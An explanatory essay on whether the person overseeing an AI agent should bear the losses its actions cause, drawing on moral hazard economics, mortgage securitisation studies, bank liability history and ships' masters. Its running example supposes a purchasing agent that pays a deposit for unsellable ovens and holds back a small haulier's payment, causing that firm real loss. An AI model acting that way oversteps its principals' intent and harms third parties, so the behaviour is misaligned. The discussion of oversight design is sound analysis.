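# Should the person accountable for an AI agent share the risks of its actions?

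## The question, and what it means to share a risk

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal someone gives it, taking many steps with tools without asking for approval of each one. Such systems book travel, write software, answer correspondence and pay bills. Each needs an overseer, a person or body that directs, checks or stops it, and the overseer often works far from where the agent's mistakes do damage. An old practice at sea is to give command to somebody on board, who is in danger whenever the ship is. Applied to AI agents, the same idea is that the person accountable for an agent should stand to lose something when it does harm. Courts and auditors follow the opposite principle, that whoever judges conduct should have no stake in the result.

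### One bad payment

Suppose a firm that imports kitchen equipment lets an AI agent place orders and make payments from the firm's account. A buyer in the purchasing department tells the agent to stock the warehouse for spring at the lowest price. A reviewer in another country, employed by a contractor, watches a log of the agent's actions and can freeze its payments. The agent finds a cheap new manufacturer and pays a non-refundable deposit of €60,000 for ovens that the firm cannot legally sell. To keep the account in credit, it also holds back money that the firm owes to a small haulage company, which cannot pay its drivers that week and loses a contract worth €20,000.

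An AI agent can spend money badly even when nobody steals anything and the bank does what the agent asks. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a family holiday. An agent with a $5,000 budget books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment and the merchants delivered every item, yet the trip is wrong. Payment systems can check whether an agent had permission to spend, but not whether it spent sensibly.

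Under existing US law, the agent cannot answer for the ovens, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). That leaves the buyer (the agent's user), the reviewer, the manager who chose the agent and set its spending limit, the firm, and the developer that built the agent. All five are connected to the payment, but in different ways, and the word "responsible", as people ordinarily use it, hides those differences.

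Authority is the recognised power to decide what the agent may do and to stop it. The manager holds most of it here. The buyer holds some, because the wording of the goal shapes everything the agent does afterwards, and the reviewer holds the freeze button. Oversight is a task, so the reviewer would still have to check the log if the contractor took the button away.

Control is the actual ability to change what happens, and it requires time and information as well as a stop button. If the log shows payments an hour after the bank has sent them, the reviewer has the authority to stop the agent but no control over those payments. The log may also omit information the reviewer needs. PYMNTS noted in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Similarly, a reviewer who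 sees only a supplier's name and a sum cannot check the payment against the buyer's instruction. Volume also limits the time for each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who goes through three hundred of an agent's proposals a day, which in an eight-hour shift leaves about a minute and a half for each.

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what happened, and to face consequences for it. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Accountability in this sense therefore always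 carries some risk of loss, though the loss may be as small as an uncomfortable board meeting. Many people bear a risk without being accountable. The haulier's drivers, for example, went unpaid but owe nobody an explanation.

Organisations also tend to remain accountable when they try to pass accountability to someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* interprets the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act as a safeguard that the organisation using the system must install. Under this interpretation of European law, the organisation remains accountable for personal data however many approvals a reviewer gives. The book presents this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between the person for whom an agent acts and the person who reviews it.

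Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. For purchases by AI agents, the rules are unsettled. Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss: a user whose instruction was unclear, the company whose model misunderstood it, a merchant whose own agent drove a harder bargain, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. No rule determines which of them is liable, but banks have started to decide by contract. In October 2026, Bank of America was limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. A month later, Citi changed its user agreement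 to tell customers that they are responsible for what agents do on their behalf, as PYMNTS reported in *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). By the end of November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America were all giving similar warnings, according to the Hindustan Times in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). A clause like Citi's exposes customers to more loss without giving them any new way to stop a bad payment.

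Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong and deserves reproach for it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that philosophers have focused on blame and neglected something more basic, the capacity to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a similar distinction to AI agents. They argue that the person who sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if that person was not at fault, because they could have taken precautions beforehand. Whether they also deserve blame is a separate question. People can be blamed for things they had very little control over, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites one legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that no overseer could realistically have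 prevented.

In 1967 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible", which Karin Boxer goes through in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it, though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and the courts held him responsible, meaning liable. Hart did not need this detail for his purpose, but the captain was also on board, so he drank every night despite being in the same danger as his passengers. An invented captain is not evidence of how real ones behave, but the story is coherent, so it is possible to share a danger without taking care. Whether sharing a danger tends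 to make people take more care is an empirical question.

### What exposure is, and the routes it takes

Exposure is the loss an overseer would personally suffer if things went wrong, however that loss came about. It depends on what the overseer could lose beforehand, so a captain who survives a shipwreck was still exposed.

How much exposure an overseer has matters less, for most purposes, than how it compares with everybody else's. The exposed share, written *s*, is the overseer's own expected loss divided by the total expected loss:

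*s* = overseer's expected loss ÷ everyone's expected loss

In the example, the total is €80,000: the firm's €60,000 deposit and the haulier's €20,000 contract. The probability of the bad payment appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If nobody compensates the haulier, the firm's share is 60,000 ÷ 80,000, or 0.75. If a court orders the firm to compensate the haulier in full, the firm's share rises to 1, although the total stays the same. The €20,000 that the firm would otherwise leave with the haulier is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. If the contractor docks €800 from the reviewer's bonus for a missed error, the reviewer's share is 0.01. If the contractor traces only one missed error in four to the person who missed it, that share drops to 0.0025. The arithmetic is easy when the losses are sums of money. When the total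 includes lives or a stretch of coast, *s* gives little more than a rough ranking of people's shares.

An overseer can be exposed to a risk in four main ways. One is shared fate, which means being in the same physical danger as the people or vehicle one controls. The standard example is a ship's captain. Ross Macfarlane, speaking to IMarEST (2024), a professional body for marine engineers, calls the ship's master "the accountable figure on location", a phrase that combines accountability with physical presence. That does little harm on a crewed ship, where the master is both accountable and present, but autonomous vessels separate the two. Myhre, Rødseth and Petersen (2020), in *Integrating accountability in the systems design*, suggest defining an autonomous system by the transfer of accountability from someone on site, such as the captain, to someone remote, such as the creator of the control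 system.

An overseer can also share the risk through money and legal penalties, which can reach them at any distance, or through the loss of career and reputation. Bovens counts both formal penalties, such as fines, and informal ones among the consequences of accountability. He gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed under the bad publicity that followed allegations of nepotism. Finally, the overseer can belong to the community that suffers the harm. An overseer who lives in the haulier's town, and whose neighbours drive its lorries, loses something when the company fails, even if no court or employer ever takes action.

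| Route | Who has it in the running example | When the loss arrives | Can someone else absorb it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Nobody | With the accident itself | Insurance can pay money but cannot take over the injury |
| Money or legal penalty | The firm; perhaps the manager or the developer | At once for the deposit; after a claim or a trial for damages | Often, through insurance or an employer |
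| Career and reputation | The reviewer and the manager | When somebody discovers the error and traces it | Hardly at all |
| Membership of the harmed community | Anyone who lives or trades among the people who lose | With the harm, and sometimes for years after | In part, if the community receives compensation |

The empty entry for shared fate is a problem for the comparison with ships. Nobody can be aboard an agent that moves money or works on files, messages and code, the way a captain is aboard a ship. Anyone who wants such an agent to have a captain has to expose that person to risk through the other three routes, which work differently from shared fate.

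One difference is that the harm from a financial loss depends on wealth. Drowning is about as bad for a rich captain as for a poor one, but losing €60,000 would ruin most reviewers and barely affect a large developer. People also cannot pay more than they own, so a reviewer with less than €1 million stands to lose no more from a €10 million liability than from a €1 million one.

The timing of a loss also matters. A captain who misjudges a reef finds out within minutes, but the manager who set the agent's spending limit may have moved to another firm by the time an auditor reviews the case, and the disgrace may then fall on a successor who never chose the agent. When a loss comes late or may fall on someone else, the accountable person's expected loss is smaller, and that person also learns less from it.

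Insurance can compensate people for a loss without leaving the overseer exposed to it. Wagman argues that a clear allocation of losses from AI agents would create a market, since companies can price and insure a risk once they know who bears it. This would help the haulier, because an insurer can pay. But an overseer with full cover swaps an uncertain large loss for a certain small premium, and so has less to lose and may take less care. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. An insurer can leave the overseer with some of the risk, for instance by making the customer pay the first part of every claim.

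Exposures also differ in how well they match the harm to others. The reviewer loses a bonus for letting a bad payment through but loses nothing for stopping a good one, so the safest course for the reviewer is to freeze anything unusual. Suppliers then wait for their money, and another small company may miss its payroll. The exposure gives the reviewer a strong incentive, but it is an incentive for self-protection, and putting a larger bonus at stake would make this worse.

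### A tanker and a car

Two familiar cases show how far shared fate falls short of sharing the harm.

The captain of an oil tanker shares the risks of fire, explosion and sinking with the crew. Any care the captain takes to avoid them also protects the coast, because a tanker that stays intact does not leak. But a tanker can run aground in calm weather and spill its cargo. The fishing towns then lose their living, though the captain was in almost no physical danger. Protecting the people on board can also conflict with protecting the coast. A damaged tanker in a storm is safer in sheltered water near the shore, where a spill would do the most harm. A captain who thinks only of the people on board will head there, so sharing the ship's risks strengthens the captain's motive to endanger the coast. Another kind of exposure, such as the threat of prosecution or a home in one of the towns, could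 give the captain a reason to consider the coast.

When a car hits a pedestrian, the driver and the pedestrian are both in the collision, but a steel frame, a seat belt and an airbag protect the driver. Each improvement in that protection lowers the driver's expected loss and leaves the pedestrian's unchanged, so *s* falls even though the driver is still in the car. The importing firm is in the driver's position. It has reserves, other suppliers and perhaps insurance against payment errors, while the haulier has one week's cash.

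Anyone who claims that an overseer "shares the risk" therefore needs to specify which loss they mean and whose loss they are comparing it with. The captain and the driver are present, exposed and in control. A ferry passenger is present and exposed but has no control. A ship's absent owner is exposed to financial loss without being present, and a harbour official watching from the quay may be present without being exposed at all.

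### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for putting an exposed person in charge of an AI agent runs as follows.

1. An overseer who is exposed to losses from the agent's actions takes more care than one who is not.
2. An overseer who takes more care oversees better: he or she catches more of the agent's harmful actions without stopping too many useful ones.
3. The exposed overseer's losses match what other people stand to lose, so that care on the overseer's own behalf protects them as well.
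4. The exposed overseer has the power to act, meaning the information, the time and the means to direct the agent or stop it.
5. Therefore authority over the agent, and accountability for what it does, should rest with an exposed overseer.

The argument works only if all four premises are true of the same person, and in the importing firm they are true of different parties. The reviewer meets the premise about power only on paper. The firm bears the largest loss, but an employee with a much smaller stake reads the logs. Baum and colleagues give a reason to expect this division in general. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence every hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but a leader who looks only at the overall pattern will notice the harm too late. They conclude that much of the overseer's power lies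 in setting the rules before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask, and in revising them after inspecting what it did. If they are right, premise 4 applies to the manager or the buyer on the day they instruct the agent, and exposure to risk that begins with the reviewer's shift comes too late to improve the decisions that matter most.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Even if exposure improves oversight, an unexposed overseer with better training, better tools or clearer judgment might do better, so step 5 must also assume that no such person is available. On a ship, one person holds both authority and accountability, but a firm could separate them. It could give the freeze button to somebody with nothing at stake and leave the manager with the duty to answer and pay for what the agent does.

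Each premise can be tested. Ships' masters, local pilots and drone crews differ in how close they are to the danger, so comparing them can help test whether people take more care when they are exposed to a risk, and whether that care extends to others. Experiments on judgement offer evidence on whether having more to lose improves a person's thinking or only makes them worry more. Auditing has a record of overseers who are required to have no stake in the outcome, and liability law includes attempts to give a stake to people who are not present.

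There are three reasons for the argument, and people who defend it often slide from one to another. The first is incentive, because people guard against their own losses. This requires exposure to a loss but not closeness to the consequences, since a fine can reach a reviewer anywhere. The second is knowledge, because people close to the consequences notice them sooner and understand them better. This depends on presence, and a warehouse worker who has handled ovens for years might have spotted the wrong model at a glance with no money at stake. The third is fairness, because nobody should take the gains from a risky activity and leave the losses to others. This reason would hold even if exposure changed nobody's behaviour, so it gives no assurance that the next payment will be any better than the last. In the importing firm, the three reasons point to different people. Incentive points to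 the manager, who has a career to lose and the power to set limits, knowledge points to the warehouse workers, and fairness points to the firm and the developer, who profit from the agent's work.

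## Moral hazard: why bearing less of a loss reduces care

The incentive argument for making overseers share an AI agent's losses rests on moral hazard, an idea economists took from insurers. Preventing a loss takes people just as much effort or money when they bear only part of it, but it saves them less. The idea predicts how much care an overseer will take when bearing a given share of the loss, and historians of banking have tested it on people who stood to lose a great deal.

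### From fire insurance to hidden effort

Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) treated moral hazard as a practical limit on insurance. Insurers would like the events they cover to be outside the customer's control, but they never fully are. House fires are largely outside the householder's control, for example, but carelessness makes them more likely. In medicine, the bill depends partly on the illness and partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how freely that doctor orders treatment. Many insurers therefore used coinsurance, under which the patient pays a fraction of each bill. Arrow also noted that doctors oversee spending on insurers' behalf by certifying that treatment is necessary, though in his account they lose nothing when spending is too high. He thought this check was far from perfect, because nobody controlled the doctors and extra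 treatment could be convenient for them and please their patients.

Arrow did not think such problems weakened the case for much wider insurance. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 with a short comment, *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, which argued that full cover can be a mistake even for people who dislike risk. A fully insured patient asks for care as though it were free. If a thousand people share a policy, a $200 visit to the doctor adds 20 cents to the patient's own premium and $199.80 to everyone else's. If every patient reasons this way, they all pay the higher premium. Pauly called this "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Arrow accepted that complete insurance is no longer best once insurance changes what people demand. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, reprints Pauly's passage and Arrow's answer in a short history also titled *The Economics of Moral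 Hazard*.

Pauly's patients are already ill, but an overseer needs to take care before any harm occurs. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) describe moral hazard at that earlier stage, where competitive insurers usually sell incomplete cover to keep customers careful.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) extended the analysis to anyone who acts on another person's behalf. Economists call the two parties the principal and the agent, but their "agent" is normally a human, such as an employee or a lawyer, so this paragraph calls them the employer and the worker. The result depends on both the worker's effort and luck, and the employer sees only the result.

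One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could observe his effort, she could pay him a fixed wage for working properly and carry the risk of breakdowns herself. Because she cannot, she has to make his pay depend on how long the machine runs. He then loses money over breakdowns that no effort would have prevented, which Holmström describes as carrying "excess responsibility" for the outcome. In the numerical version, the repairman makes half as much effort under the best available contract as he would if the owner could observe him.

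Holmström also proved that any additional information about the worker's effort, however imperfect, allows a contract that is better for both sides. On this account, an employer who can see more of what an overseer does has less need to expose the overseer to losses.

### A model of care

A small model with invented numbers makes the relationship exact. Suppose an AI agent could cause a harm of $1,000,000. The overseer can buy units of care, written *e*, at $1,000 a year each. A unit might be a block of hours spent testing the agent or reading its logs. The annual chance of the harm is 0.10/(1 + *e*), which is 10% with no care, 5% with one unit and 2% with four. The overseer bears a share *s* of the harm and pays for all of the care, so the yearly cost to the overseer is:

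1,000*e* + *s* × 100,000/(1 + *e*)

Another unit of care costs $1,000 and reduces the overseer's own expected loss by roughly 100,000*s*/(1 + *e*)². A self-interested overseer adds care until those two amounts are equal, which happens when:

(1 + *e*)² = 100*s*

| Overseer's share, *s* | Units of care, *e* | Annual chance of harm | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
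| 0.01 | 0 | 10% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 5% | $1,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2% | $4,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 1% | $9,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.5% | $19,000 | $5,000 | $24,000 |

With a share of 0.01, the overseer takes no care. The first unit of care would reduce total expected harm by $50,000 a year, but it would save the overseer only $500 and cost them $1,000. The reviewer at the importing firm has this share.

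An overseer who bears the whole loss takes nine units of care, which leaves a 1% risk. Stopping there is right because a tenth unit would cost $1,000 and prevent about $909 of expected harm. Disasters will sometimes happen even when the overseer bears the whole loss, so a disaster alone doesn't prove the overseer was careless.

Most of the benefit comes well before full exposure. Raising the share from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the total cost by $76,000, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 saves only another $5,000. With this formula, halving the risk always takes four times the share. Other formulas would give different numbers, but wherever care has diminishing returns, the last part of an overseer's exposure tends to add much less safety than the early part.

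The overseer's share of a loss can be 4 if the penalty is larger than the harm, for instance when a court fines the overseer $4 million for a $1 million loss. The fine moves money from the overseer to the state, so it doesn't add to society's total cost. The overseer responds by buying 19 units of care, and the last ten cost $10,000 but prevent only $5,000 of expected harm. Society ends up exactly as badly off as with an overseer who bears a quarter of the loss. If the excess penalty is a prison term or a ruined career, the result is worse, because nobody receives what the overseer loses. An overseer taking excessive care might demand approval for trivial steps or refuse to use the AI agent for work it does well.

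In the model, the overseer also takes more care if someone else pays part of the cost of care, even if the overseer's share of the harm stays the same. If the overseer pays only a share *t* of that cost, the equation becomes (1 + *e*)² = 100*s*/*t*. An overseer who bears a quarter of the harm and pays a quarter of the cost takes the full nine units of care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) cites Greenwald and Stiglitz's argument for subsidising home fire extinguishers, since insured homeowners have too little reason to buy them. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to make checking easier for the person who does it, through clearer logs and more time for each decision.

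### Why more exposure can make oversight worse

Most people dislike risk and want to be paid to carry it. A person will usually want more than $10,000, the average loss, to accept a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. In the table, raising the overseer's share from a quarter of the loss to all of it saves $5,000 a year. If the overseer wants more than that in extra pay for the added worry, the quarter share is cheaper at those levels of care. Many overseers could not pay $1,000,000 anyway.

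*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives a formula for how strong incentives should be when pay rises in a straight line with results. The worker should bear a fraction 1/(1 + *r*σ²*c″*) of the outcome, where *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² how much luck affects the result, and *c″* how quickly additional effort becomes burdensome. If their product is 3, the best fraction is a quarter. Incentives should therefore be weak when the result depends mostly on luck.

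That is a serious difficulty for the oversight of rare harms. In the care model, an overseer who does nothing still has a 90% chance of a year without harm, and one in a hundred overseers who do everything right has a catastrophe. A single year's result is therefore weak evidence of how careful the overseer was. Holmström's answer is to tie rewards and penalties to whatever gives information about the worker's conduct. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the householder should pay a fixed amount towards any burglary and the insurer should pay the rest, however large. By the same logic, a reviewer who can influence whether a bad payment goes through, but not its size, should face a fixed penalty. An employer could also plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, which would provide more information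 than waiting for a disaster.

Rewarding measured performance creates another problem when a job has several parts. Holmström and Milgrom begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. The mathematical model supports the opponents' reasoning, because when two tasks compete for the same hours and the employer can measure only one, rewarding that task draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no performance incentive.

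Holmström's lecture gives examples of how pressure to improve measured results can lead people to cheat or neglect risks. Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers' sales every day, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, after a federal law tied consequences to test results, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. Holmström also suspects that pressure for successful exploration contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since a short delay in servicing a backup system seems to carry little risk and doesn't affect the measures that managers watch.

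A reviewer of an AI agent's work has the same kind of job. The contractor can count the payments the reviewer clears and the known errors that slip through, but will have much more trouble measuring whether the reviewer noticed an odd pattern across ten suppliers. A larger penalty for missed errors may leave the reviewer less time to look for such patterns.

Holmström and Milgrom offer two ways round this. An employer can weaken the reward for the competing task, such as speed, so that the worker gives up less by being careful. Or it can put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A firm could pay one reviewer by results for clearing routine payments, and give another a fixed salary to investigate the agent's more unusual behaviour.

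### Lenders who sell their loans

American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis seemed to be a large test of moral hazard. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to be bundled into securities, so other people bore the loss if a borrower stopped paying. In the care model, a lender that expects to sell a loan has a lower *s* and so checks the borrower less thoroughly.

Investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with a credit score of at least 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this cutoff rather than simply comparing sold loans with kept ones, which may differ in other ways. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally creditworthy, but a lender could sell the second borrower's loan more easily. Any sharp difference in defaults between them might therefore come from the lender's own behaviour.

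Keys and colleagues studied more than one million home loans made between 2001 and 2006, concentrating on those with little paperwork, where a lender has to make an effort to find out whether the borrower's income is secure. More than twice as many of these loans appeared in securities just above the cutoff as just below it. The loans above it should have been slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was 10% to 25% higher, an increase of about half a percentage point to one percentage point on an average of 5%. The researchers found no significant difference in defaults for loans with full paperwork, which had a similar cutoff at 600. Buyers of those loans could see most of what mattered, so lenders had less chance to be careless.

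Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, rejected the central inference. They traced the 620 rule to instructions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, gave lenders in the 1990s. The instructions required lenders to use credit score cutoffs when deciding how thoroughly to examine an applicant. Lenders following them would check applicants above 620 less carefully whether or not they meant to sell the loan.

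The original data covered only loans lenders had sold, so they could not show whether the proportion sold changed at 620. In an earlier version of their paper, Bubb and Kaufman examined data that also included loans lenders had kept. Defaults jumped at 620 and at 660, but the proportion sold did not. Keys and colleagues had also used new lending laws in Georgia and New Jersey as a test, assuming that the laws only made loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman disputed this evidence because the laws' main purpose was to reduce defaults directly, and because they found no effect on the proportion of loans sold.

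Three members of the original team, Keys, Seru and Vig, defended a narrower result in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). Using data on both sold and kept loans, they found that securitisation affected screening for subprime loans with little paperwork, through the proportion of loans sold and how quickly lenders could sell them. They had argued that Bubb and Kaufman blurred the effect by pooling two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other supplying private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman replied that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also objected to singling out loans with little paperwork, because deciding how much paperwork to demand is part of a lender's screening.

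The cutoff is therefore weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless in general. It is more plausible that selling made them careless with loans that buyers could not easily check, but this is still disputed. The two sides are closer on whether oversight can help. Keys, Seru and Vig concluded that more checkable information and closer monitoring of lenders can reduce moral hazard, and Bubb and Kaufman read the cutoffs as evidence that large buyers had some success in controlling lenders' behavior. A party with little exposure to a loss may still take care if someone who bears the loss can inspect its work.

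In 2010, Congress required the firms that make or bundle mortgages to keep 5% of the risk. In the care model, someone who bears 5% of a loss takes only about 1.2 units of care, which leaves a 4.5% chance of harm. The model's numbers are not estimates for mortgages, but they illustrate how a rule can make everyone bear some of the risk and still leave them taking far less care than they would if they bore all of it.

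### Bankers who had to pay

The history of banking provides better evidence, because lawmakers changed how much bankers could lose. The bankers most like an overseer are the managers who choose the risks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after a law took effect, by protecting some of their household's wealth from creditors. Two managers could therefore have different amounts at stake because they married at different times.

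Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability fell the most, as one would expect if lower liability was the cause. The delay in admitting losses is especially relevant to oversight, because it hid the results of the greater risks these bankers took.

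Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a $100 share lost the share and could also have to pay up to another $100 towards the bank's debts. Some states applied ordinary limited liability to the banks they regulated, so shareholders in those banks could lose only what they had invested. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress, which included closures, takeovers and emergency fundraising. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over.

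Double liability is suited to testing incentives because shareholders paid only after a bank had failed. Their money could not keep the bank open, so any difference in survival had to come from how people behaved beforehand. In 1928, limited-liability banks had not borrowed more or held less cash than double-liability banks. Their bankers may instead have made riskier loans or gambled after their first losses, or their depositors may have lost confidence because they knew that nobody would have to compensate them.

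Depositors did react to liability rules. In *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) compared state-chartered banks in New York, which had double liability, with those in New Jersey, which had limited liability. They used nationally chartered banks, which had double liability in both states, as a baseline to separate the effect of liability from that of local conditions. During the Depression, the limited-liability banks lost an additional 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. But they found no evidence that banks with double liability had been more cautious before the Depression, at least in how much cash and capital they held.

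Their explanation is that double liability made shareholders more watchful and depositors, who could expect compensation, less so. The two effects may have cancelled out. If so, exposing one party to a loss can make another less watchful. The haulier in the running example might have seen less need to chase a late payment or keep more cash in reserve if it had known that the importing firm would cover any loss.

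Research on double liability is mixed. Mitchener and Richardson found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital in states that limited their owners' liability. Grossman (2001) concluded in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. Aldunate and colleagues, whose sample matches individual banks more closely than earlier work did, found a benefit in such a crisis. Their result and the New England study are good evidence that the risk of personal loss can restrain people who control financial risks. Neither is evidence about the effect of physical presence, since a banker could suffer these losses while living in another town.

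Political support for double liability did not last. Many shareholders received demands for payment during the Depression, when they were already short of money. The rule did apply to the people who made decisions, since managers and directors usually held substantial stakes, but it also applied to many shareholders who had played no part in running the bank. Legislators repealed it after 1933, relying on deposit insurance and government supervision instead.

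### From bankers to the overseers of AI agents

The care model applies most easily to the people who decide how an AI agent will work. A manager chooses how much testing to pay for, how high to set the spending limit and how many reviewers to hire. More testing, a lower limit and more reviewers all cost the firm money and reduce the chance of harm, but outsiders find these choices hard to judge, as they did a banker's lending decisions. If the firm can leave losses with the haulier, it has a financial reason to choose less testing and higher limits. Making the firm pay for the losses removes that reason, and if the firm passes some of the loss on to the manager, the manager also has a financial reason to take care.

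The reviewer fits the model less well. According to the equation, someone with a share of 0.01 or less should take no care, but most employees take some because they have professional pride, dislike harming strangers, or have a supervisor who checks their work. The contractor also pays for the reviewer's hours, so the main personal burdens of taking care are the tedium of close attention and the risk of falling behind. Better tools and a slower queue may improve the reviewer's work more than a larger penalty would.

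Exposing overseers to losses makes them more careful only where they have the power to prevent harm. Suppose half of the original 10% risk comes from payments that the overseer sees only after the bank has sent them. The chance of harm is then 0.05 + 0.05/(1 + *e*), which stays at about 5.7% even when the overseer is fully exposed. That overseer's expected loss is roughly $57,000 a year, and $50,000 of it comes from payments that no checking could have stopped. A larger penalty would do almost nothing about those payments, whereas a delay on outgoing payments would give the overseer a chance to stop them.

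The care model does not apply to the AI agent itself. Its equation describes someone who has something to lose, finds care burdensome and weighs that burden against the possible loss. An AI agent has no savings, career or household, and its owner pays any fine for its mistakes. Whether rewards and penalties in training can have a similar effect is a separate question about how AI systems learn. An agent may well check its own work, such as by comparing an oven with the safety rules before it pays the deposit, but how much it checks depends on how the developer trained it and how much computing time the firm will buy. In the care model, the developer and the firm make these decisions about *e*, and their own *s* governs them.

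## Being on board: ship's masters and pilots

The New England bank managers could have lost their savings even if they had run their banks from another town. Ship's masters and airline pilots work on board, where an accident can kill them. But being on board also lets them see and feel what the vehicle is doing and act at once when something breaks. A good safety record among them would therefore not prove that danger makes them careful. Now that people can control ships and aircraft remotely, regulators and researchers have begun to consider these aspects of being on board separately.

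### The office of master and pilot in command

The master commands a merchant ship. The owner decides what the ship carries and where it goes, but the master makes the final decisions on safety, a power that seafarers call overriding authority. The pilot in command of an aircraft has similar authority over the flight, even when someone else is at the controls. Both must answer for how they use that power.

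A ship's master also has duties towards other people. Leite Neves da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges each state to put its ships in the charge of qualified masters and officers, and to require those masters to help people in danger at sea. This help benefits strangers and takes up the master's time, so self-preservation would never lead a master to give it. Masters must also see to the safe evacuation of their own ship.

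Sharing the ship's fate gives a master who wants to stay alive a reason to keep it off the rocks, even without a rule. Everyone else on board has the same reason. The difference between this motive and the duties becomes clear when a ship is already sinking.

### Captains and crews in shipwrecks

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, studied more than 15,000 passengers and crew on 18 ships lost between 1852 and 2011. They examined whether men let women and children go first, and whether crews put passengers before themselves. Their main results exclude the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* because earlier researchers had based their theories on those two wrecks.

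In the other 16 disasters, crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers on the same ship. Elinder and Erixson also analysed all 18 ships separately and found that the crew had a clear survival advantage on nine, while neither group had one on the rest. Nine of 16 captains went down with their ships. If crews had regularly stayed until the passengers were safe, their death rate should have been higher than the passengers'. The researchers concluded that "every man for himself" best describes these evacuations.

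The crew figures don't fully support that conclusion. Crew members know the corridors, often have emergency training and hear early how bad the damage is. Some also have to handle the lifeboats. A sailor could spend half an hour helping passengers and still have a better chance of surviving than they did. The captains' deaths are also hard to interpret, since a captain who drowned may have been trapped, and one who lived may have been the last to leave.

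The study covers only ships that were lost, so it cannot show whether sharing the danger makes captains better at avoiding wrecks, which the incentive argument depends on. It is more informative about evacuation. While a ship is sound, the captain and the passengers both want to keep it safe. Once places in the boats run short, one person's escape may mean another's death. The danger that gave the captain a reason to protect the ship then becomes a reason to leave it, which is why the duty to stay matters at that moment.

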